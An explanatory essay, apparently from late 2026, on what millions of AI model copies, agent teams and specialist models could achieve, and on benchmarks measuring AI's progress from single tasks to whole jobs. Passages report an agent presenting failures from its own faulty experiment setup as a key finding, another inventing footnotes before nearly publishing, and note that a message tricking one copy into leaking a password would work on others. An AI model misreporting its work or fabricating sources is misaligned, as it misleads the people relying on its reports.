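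Part of this may come from the tests. Once a model gets the easy questions right, a larger share of its remaining "errors" will be on questions that are badly worded or have a wrong answer key. Both studies also used models that are now old. But companies train on much of the same public text, so we should expect their models to share some blind spots, and copies of a single model to share even more.

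Copies of a model don't always make the same mistakes, because a model usually picks each word with some randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by up to 17.9 percentage points. Voting can remove errors that occur in only some attempts, but it can't correct an error that most attempts share.

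Copies are most useful when a program can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. But if the model lacks an idea that the proof requires, all 500 attempts may fail. Duplicated work is a further problem in research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same discovery is almost worthless.

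### When teams of agents beat one agent

A company can divide work among copies of a model instead of having every copy answer the same question. On Anthropic's own research test, a team made up of a lead agent and helpers did 90% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent. The test suited a team because the helpers could search for different facts at the same time. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent typically used about four times as many, so some of the team's advantage came from doing more work. Anthropic found most programming tasks less suitable because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel.

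In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison by testing 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks.

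Despite the last result, teams will probably remain useful as models improve, because better models also make it possible to attempt larger projects, which offer more work to divide. Teams lose ground on sequential tasks because each handover between agents can lose something important, while a single agent has no handovers. If each handover preserves everything important 95% of the time, ten in a row all succeed only about 60% of the time.

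A single model can also get some of the benefits of a team by debating with itself. Evans and colleagues describe experiments on two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose written reasoning often resembled a debate, with different voices raising objections and checking one another. The developers had rewarded the models only for correct answers, not for reasoning this way. Making the reasoning more conversational improved accuracy on hard problems. Because the voices all draw on one set of weights, they may catch careless mistakes more easily than gaps in the model's knowledge.

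Most of the evidence on AI ability comes from models working alone, so forecasters have little basis for estimating what a million agents could do together. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes AI benchmarks for this focus on models in isolation, and argues that researchers who treated collective intelligence as the goal might build very different systems.

### What copies can do that people cannot

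Copies also have advantages that no human workforce has. A company can find the combination of model, instructions and tools that does a job best and run ten thousand copies of it. When a better model comes out, the company can upgrade them all at once.

Copies are also easier to coordinate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) points out that digital agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly. A human organisation of the same size needs layers of managers. Agents built on one model may also be less likely to pursue conflicting goals, and they begin with the same background knowledge, so none has to explain basic chemistry to another.

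The largest potential advantage is merged learning. If ten million copies each worked for one hour and the model learned from all of them, it would gain ten million hours of experience, or about 125 human careers of 80,000 hours each. Self-driving cars already learn somewhat like this. Drexler notes that their developers can gather millions of miles of driving data a day from many cars and use it to train one system. Epoch AI thinks that digital workers who shared what they learned could pick up missing skills very quickly.

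The 125 careers are an upper limit, because much of the experience would be repetitive. Customers may also refuse to let a developer train on their work, and today's models mostly can't learn continually from their jobs. In principle, developers could let copies learn separately and then combine the changes to their weights, but changes that help with one job can interfere with those that help with another.

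Copying a model exactly also copies its weaknesses. If an attacker finds a message that tricks one copy into revealing a password, the same message will probably work on most of the others. A hospital would have a similar problem if all its doctors had the same gap in their training, but human hiring makes that unlikely.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Some researchers expect general ability to come from many specialised systems rather than from a single model. Drexler set out an early version of this view in January 2019 and called it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated a related question in 2008, whether powerful AI would come from one project or from a whole economy.

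A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that an AI system performs for someone, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI research and development consists of many separate tasks.
2. Companies can automate those tasks bit by bit, with different systems for interpreting requests, suggesting designs, building and testing software, and making upgrades.
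3. Together, these systems provide the service of developing new services.
4. A collection of services that can add whatever it lacks could eventually cover almost every task, although no single agent in it could do everything.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides by Drexler, says that "automated service development *is* general intelligence". For example, if a hospital wanted AI to schedule its operating rooms, one system would work out what the hospital needed, and others would design, build and test the scheduler. The finished product would only do scheduling and would not need to be able to build AI. Together, the systems that built it would be general because they could produce a specialized product for nearly any customer.

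Drexler expected specialisation because many fields have little to do with each other. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately, and merging the daily work of all four would bring little benefit. A single system that merged them would have to recreate the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them. He found it "difficult to imagine" what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge.

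That part of the argument now looks weak. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month later, and its successors can answer questions in all four of those fields with one set of weights. Drexler himself suggests that a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, which also favours broad models. A broad model can provide narrow services, and giving it different instructions may be the cheapest way to get the thousandth one.

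Other parts of Drexler's argument have held up better. He distinguished learning from competence, meaning that the process that trains a system can be separate from the system that does the work. Most models work this way today, since their weights stay fixed during use. AI companies have also automated their own research step by step, much as he expected, although general models do much of that work.

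### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a similar idea, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent divides up the work of writing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

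The economic argument for many different systems is that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates a market for specialised agents and for routers that send each task to the right one. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make this market easier to build. If connecting agents remains difficult and expensive, agents will have few connections and general ability will come later.

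A patchwork could also arrive without a clear date. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents may form without any release before which someone could test it. Its skills might accumulate slowly, or a better coordinating system might suddenly let existing agents do much more together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They would count a network that hires people for narrow tasks or physical work as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, provided AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

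The financial example is less convincing than it was, because the four agents differ mainly in their tools, and one strong model with access to search, documents and code can now do all four jobs. Dividing the work may still save time, but it doesn't require different models. The hypothesis is more plausible where agents differ in something another company can't easily copy, such as private records, legal permission to act or control of a laboratory.

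### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) defends specialists by arguing that human experts are much narrower than they seem. He replies to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that explains gravity, electrostatics and sound. They contrast it with a large collection of separate calculators.

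Kilov answers that most human intelligence would fail their test. In a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people were asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant. In another, everyone succeeded when the researchers told them to use the story.

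Experts have similar limits. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator, but earlier experience with that simulator did. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the more expert players found it harder to adapt. Kilov argues that experts often appear flexible because they have seen so many cases that few are really new to them.

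He concludes that if people count as intelligent, an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules should count too, even if the modules share no deep principles. That seems reasonable as a point about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show that an archipelago would progress like a person or a general model. A radiologist who is bad at finding Waldo can practise, and could have trained as a surgeon instead, whereas a fixed module for retinal scans can't learn another task. Somebody would have to build a new module for each new kind of problem. An archipelago would therefore support rapid change only if new modules were easy to build, or if the system could build them itself, as Drexler proposes.

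Kilov's evidence about creativity is more favourable to large numbers of copies. He cites research suggesting that each creative work has a roughly constant chance of success, so people who produce more have more successes. If that holds for AI, millions of copies could produce a great many good ideas by trying more of them. However, the copies would have to try different ideas, and copies of a single model are weakest at that.

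### Intelligence as a social process

Evans and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for intelligence in any single mind. In their account, which resembles Henrich's idea of the collective brain, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Institutions used writing, law and bureaucracy, for example, to plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand what the accounts did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people and even more AI agents working together, and to resemble the growth of a city more than the rise of one giant mind.

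This is a good argument against imagining a lone genius in a computer, but a weaker one against imagining a country of geniuses, which is already a society. Evans and colleagues describe agents that make new copies, give them different subtasks and combine the results. They also argue that an institution depends more on its roles than on who fills them, as a courtroom depends on having a judge, lawyers and a jury. On that view, copies of one model could fill every role.

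A real court benefits from having people who see the case differently. If the judge, both lawyers and all twelve jurors were the same model with different instructions, they could argue at length and still miss the same flaw in the evidence. So the social view gives a company good reason to vary its agents, and probably to use more than one model for important checks, but it doesn't require a separate model for every profession.

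### The economics of generalists and specialists

The choice between one large model and many specialists will depend largely on cost. A general model spreads the cost of its training over all its customers. Training in one field can also improve performance in others, although the evidence is uneven. A general model is convenient because a customer needs only one contract and problems can span several fields. For example, a biochemist and a lawyer may both need to assess a new drug, and a legal model not trained in biochemistry might fail to flag that an unusual side effect matters to the case.

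Specialists take less computation to run. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "societies" of small models with about 3 to 32 billion parameters, each an expert in one domain. A small general model splits up questions and sends the parts to these experts. By the formula above, a specialist with 10 billion parameters needs a tenth of the operations per token of a generalist with 100 billion active parameters. Small models can also run on phones and laptops, which saves energy in datacenters, and their owners can replace one expert without retraining the rest.

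Suppose a specialist model costs $2 million to build and $1 per million tokens to run, while a generalist of equal quality costs $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5. The specialist saves $9 per million tokens, so it pays for itself after about 222 billion tokens, or 222,000 tasks at a million tokens each. A large insurer might process that many claims in a year, but a small law firm would never have that many tasks.

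Falling prices make the investment riskier. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the generalist's price would drop from $10 to about 77 cents per million tokens within a year, and even a specialist that cost nothing to run would then save only that much. Specialists get cheaper too, but the amount they save shrinks. They make most sense for simple tasks done in enormous volumes, where small savings add up.

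Belova and colleagues also expect specialist models to reason better. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise rules for models to learn from. For other fields, they would build an explicit map of concepts and relationships, such as a network linking drugs, genes and diseases, and then use it to generate training exercises. This might work well, but it isn't a strong argument for separate models, because a large AI company could train a general model on the same exercises.

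Private data are a better reason to specialise. Hospitals, law firms and manufacturers have valuable internal records that they don't want to give to an AI company. A manufacturer can train its own small model on its records and keep everything on its own computers. It can also let a general model read the relevant documents, or pay for a privately fine-tuned version. Customers who trust either of these last two arrangements have less need for a separate model.

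Liability also favours narrower products. A hospital that has to answer for mistakes will want a system whose makers have tested it thoroughly on one job and will not change it without notice. Drexler similarly argues that stable, task-focused products are easier to test before release. An update meant to improve a general model's programming could also change how it reads a scan. A developer can still build a narrow product on a general model by fixing the version and restricting the task, which is mainly what the hospital needs.

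The most likely outcome is therefore a small number of large general models, each adapted to many roles, alongside small specialised models for high-volume work and for organisations that can't share their data. When developers improved an underlying model, most of its adapted versions would benefit, but not all at once. A bank or hospital that had spent months testing one version would have to test the next before switching.

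## From single tasks to whole jobs

A million copies of a model can replace a million workers only if each copy can do a whole job. Most evidence about AI comes from separate tasks that a person chose, described and later checked. A job also includes choosing, describing and checking the tasks, so a system that can do 95% of them may still need a person to supervise it all day.

### The drop-in remote worker

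In *Situational Awareness*, written in 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that the chatbots of the time were much less useful than their intelligence would allow. He blamed a few practical limits, and called removing them "unhobbling". Three mattered most:

1. A chatbot knew nothing about the company it was helping. Aschenbrenner compared it to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. He expected longer contexts to let it read the company's documents and messages.
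2. It answered almost at once. GPT-4 could think usefully for a few hundred tokens, which he counted as a few minutes of human work at 100 tokens a minute. A thousand times as many tokens would be about a working week.
3. It could only exchange text, while a remote worker can also join calls and use ordinary software.

Without these limits, Aschenbrenner expected a chatbot to become an agent that could join a company, message its colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He also thought the economic effect could come suddenly. Companies have to redesign their procedures to get much out of a chatbot, but an agent that joins like a new employee would need far less preparation. Firms that had not adopted the weaker models could therefore go straight to the stronger one.

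Developers have since removed much of the second and third limits. Reasoning models can now work on a problem for hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer software, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The first limit has eased less, because a model that has read a company's files still doesn't learn from working there as an employee does.

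Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an Economic Turing Test to tell when such a worker has arrived. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, with each job counting in proportion to its pay. In an economy of nine clerks earning $40,000 each and one specialist earning $360,000, an AI that passed only as the specialist would reach 50%.

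The test is better than most benchmarks in that the employer judges the whole job. But a trial period may be too short to reveal rare mistakes. If an agent makes one ruinous mistake every 250 working days on average, it has a 79% chance of getting through a 60-day trial without one. A company that then ran 10,000 copies would see about 40 such mistakes a day. Ten thousand people with the same error rate would make as many, but their mistakes would be less likely to share a cause and happen all at once.

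### What a job involves besides its tasks

Employers pay people partly to decide what is worth doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use agents, reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text the agents wrote. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, since a decision to drop a project can take one sentence. METR tested this kind of judgment more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

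Employees also know many things that nobody has written down. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch AI's style. Claude produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Unwritten rules are also hard to explain. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that the researcher Anson Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments, over two rounds, on an article it had drafted. The result still had so many small faults that he would rather have started again.

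Long projects add a further difficulty, because each result changes what the next step should be. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported early results from a test of whole research projects. The agents had to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's gains, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

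A good employee also notices when something has gone wrong. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most researchers would have suspected the setup. An error like this is worse than an ordinary wrong answer because the reader has to know enough to doubt the finding.

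Finally, someone has to be responsible for the work. When Ho had an agent copy an article onto Substack, a newsletter site, it invented the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. An employer can discipline a careless employee, and a court can hold a negligent doctor liable, but neither can do much to an agent. The company that uses the agent carries the risk, so it will usually want a person to check anything important. Better models alone don't remove this need, but a long record of good work might, if it persuaded companies and their insurers to accept the risk.

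### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates compound quickly in long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 |

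Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. Improving accuracy from 98% to 99% raises that length from 34 steps to 69, though the same gain may look trivial on a benchmark of short questions.

The formula underestimates the chance of success on work that an agent can check as it goes. Suppose 2% of steps go wrong, but a check catches 90% of the errors and the agent repeats those steps until they pass. About 0.2% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of completing 50 steps correctly rises from 36% to 90%. Coding agents benefit constantly from such checks because they can run the code after every change.

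If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance of success is about 60%, roughly the same as for an agent that makes half as many mistakes and never checks. Because copies of a model share many errors, a second copy may be a poor checker, and even a rival company's model may not help much. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes tests of agents that had to follow business policies. When two models from different companies failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the result agrees with academic research on correlated errors.

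An agent can also retry the whole task. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success. But unless a program can recognise the successful attempt, a person has to compare five long pieces of work, which may take longer than doing the task. Retrying also cannot take back an email that the agent has already sent.

### How long a task AI can finish

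*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI's progress towards longer work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, regardless of how long the model takes.

METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then runs the model on all of them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has this form:

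Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half.

In the original study, METR timed people on three sets of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. It estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 and a half hours.

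That figure can easily mislead. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the length of task it completed 80% of the time, was only about one hour. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 4 hours 40 minutes. The actual gap is much larger, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model, so it fails at some short ones and succeeds at some very long ones. An employer would care more about the one-hour figure, and even 80% reliability is far too low for many jobs.

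The estimates for long tasks also rest on few examples. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. Ho cites a finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to as little as three minutes. These shorter horizons have grown at about the same rate, however, so visual computer work may be several years behind programming rather than permanently out of reach.

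In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more tasks without a single right answer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at programming. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

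### Tests based on paid work

Some benchmarks use tasks from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations, and experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 matched the experts within months of the benchmark's release, and Epoch AI thought in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably even better. Yet AI's economic effects remained small.

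Results are very different on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, by a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

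A model can match experts on GDPval and fail most of these projects because the two tests involve different kinds of work. GDPval gives the model a well-defined task and the files it needs. A freelance project often consists of several linked files, such as a 3D model with drawings and an animation, and one broken file can make a client reject the whole project. The index also includes a lot of visual work, which models are weak at. It is therefore a poor guide to how well AI does an accountant's work, but it does show that success on separate tasks doesn't guarantee success on a whole job.

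Epoch AI's tests of its own work come closer to a single job. Ho began in February 2026 with three tasks:

- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. The site ran, but many of its predictions were wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write the article that Ho decided he would rather rewrite.
- Two agents had to copy an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website. Claude struggled even to copy and paste the text, while ChatGPT's agent managed that but made up the footnotes.

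Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task on its first try by the end of 2026, and expected that chance to reach 50% at dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, Hong and her colleagues had expanded the experiment, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. This is not the same as doing 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix what the models got wrong, which may be the hardest part. In November, Hong tested newer models and found that none met the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

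Epoch's scores understate progress in one way. Hong and her colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once AI can do it, the test will contain only work AI can't yet do, and scores can stay low even as AI improves.

The ORGWorld benchmark puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. People have bad days too,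 but they usually recognise them and put things right the next morning.

The hardest expert work is still mostly beyond AI agents. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested agents on tasks from 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. They picked tasks to challenge the best models, which partly explains the low score. The score is more useful as a baseline for measuring progress than as an estimate of how much expert work AI can do.

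### Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies can observe whether agents finish the work their own staff give them, whereas benchmarks only imitate such work. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

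OpenAI described an earlier version of the method in September. An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The analysis leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes, which may remove much of the work that is hardest to judge. It also counts how often the researcher had to step in. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

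Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change over time. If they learn which tasks agents are good at, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. If they give a better model harder work, the rate will rise more slowly than the model's ability. The doubling since March is therefore not a clean measure of ability, and OpenAI gives a similar warning.

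Success rates also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A likely reason is that monitoring mostly means watching for familiar warning signs, whereas code for running models has to be fast and correct on particular hardware and fit into a large existing system. Both tasks are part of AI research, and a company that automated the monitoring would still need people to write the code.

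Even so, these agents are very valuable. In a hypothetical survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep them. Several teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. An agent can take over part of a service that people used to provide without completely replacing anyone.

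In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not be good judges of who led the work. It is also a share of all the work, including work that nobody would have done without AI. If Anthropic's staff had done as much as before and Claude had added 35% more, Claude's share would also have been 26%.

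METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside view in November, after Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines. Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection depends heavily on the curve's shape. If Claude's share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 51% the following February, while an S-shaped curve reaches about 92%. Neither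 curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first.

### Jaggedness and how long it may last

The uneven results within a single job are an example of jaggedness, meaning that AI can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that seem similar or easier. The website in Ho's test would have taken a person several days, and Claude Code at least produced something that worked. Copying an article took Ho about two hours of boring clicking, but the agents failed badly at it. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It makes automation hard to predict because people judge difficulty by what other people find hard.

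Jaggedness also differs between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering.

Reed expects jaggedness to last longer than people expect, even after they allow for this. He calls the rule Toner's Law, after the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. He reasons that most kinds of work lack the data models need for practice. Automating AI research wouldn't supply that data, because a model learns nothing about running a hospital ward by improving its own code.

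Reinforcement learning also needs a way to grade each attempt. This is hard for decisions such as which research direction to choose, because the results may take years to appear and may still be open to argument.

Financial incentives favor the same skills. Ho estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Programmers' total pay is about nine times that of writers, so an AI developer has a much stronger reason to improve a model's programming than its prose. Programming is also easier to check and better documented. These three causes reinforce one another, so models are likely to stay weak in roughly the same areas.

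One reason to expect jaggedness to fade is that some gaps have closed quickly. Fable 5's rate on the Remote Labor Index was six times that of the best agent at the index's release. Once developers know about a weakness that customers care about, they can usually train against it. Jaggedness can also persist but stop mattering to employers, because if every ability improves, even at different speeds, the weakest will eventually be good enough for a given job.

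Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks this process is well advanced. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. The model still falls well short of people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem, so the gaps are harder to describe. His definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

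Models still make simple errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

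That fall shows that many of the remaining errors vary with the attempt or the wording. If models only ever failed the same 3% of questions, repeating the test would leave their score at 97%. If each try instead had an independent 97% chance of being right, all five would be right only 86% of the time. Comparing several attempts could remove some of these errors, but that does little for an agent that has already acted on its first answer.

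Judgment is a more persistent weakness. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges. Guessing would give 50%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

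With only 92 pairs, luck moves a score by about five percentage points in either direction, so a single result slightly above or below 50% means little. The experts may also share opinions that later research will prove wrong. Even so, the newest models showed no sign of the steady improvement they show in programming and mathematics. Research leaders make similar choices between proposals every week, so a weakness here matters more than the small share of working time these choices take would suggest.

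The evidence therefore supports a mixed view. The crude gaps are closing, while those that involve judgment or vision are closing more slowly.

### A threshold or a gradual handover

Delegating a single task to an AI often makes sense only past a threshold, where checking and repairing the AI's work takes less time than doing the task alone. Suppose an agent completes 46% of tasks that take a person three hours, and the person has to redo the rest from scratch. Delegating then saves time only if checking each result takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. When a better model or an easier check moves a task past the threshold, people have a good reason to delegate it, as Epoch did with simple charts.

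A job contains many such tasks, which cross the threshold at different times, so the share of work that AI does tends to rise gradually. Users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, have been delegating larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users asked it to do something that would take a person over an hour. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task of more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. These figures count requests, many of which may have failed, but they show people handing over work piece by piece.

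A job also changes as AI takes over some of its tasks. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If AI writes better questions, the hard part becomes understanding them well enough to ask a good follow-up. He expects to spend more of his time managing several AIs and doing loosely defined work. He thinks people who reduce a job to one or two tasks will underestimate how long it takes to automate.

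Complete replacement could still come quite suddenly. If every job consisted of 20 tasks, and each task had the same chance of being one that AI can do, then AI that could do 90% of tasks would be able to do all 20 in only 12% of jobs. At 95% the figure would be 36%, and at 99% it would be 82%. Progress from 90% to 99% might feel like more of the same to model developers, but it would take AI from a partial helper in most jobs to a possible replacement for the workers in most of them.

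Real tasks are not independent, because many jobs depend on the same few difficult abilities, such as setting priorities and noticing mistakes. An advance in one of these abilities would remove an obstacle from many jobs at once, which could make the change even more sudden. But if these abilities prove hard to train, the change could take years longer.

"Drop-in" is therefore a poor description of how AI has entered work so far, although it may suit a later stage. Aschenbrenner describes an AI worker that arrives ready to take over a job, which leaves out the period when people hand over one task at a time. That period was well under way by December 2026. The best early sign that it is ending would be AI systems getting steadily better at choosing what to do and catching their own errors, even if average benchmark scores hardly moved.

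## How much faster change goes when expert labour is plentiful

If companies end up with millions of artificial experts, each able to do a whole job, how much faster the world changes will depend on what else the work needs. Amodei treats this as a question about the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing the language economists use for labour and capital. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes.

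### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a country of geniuses:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells divide at their own pace, and when each experiment builds on the last, nobody can run them all at once.
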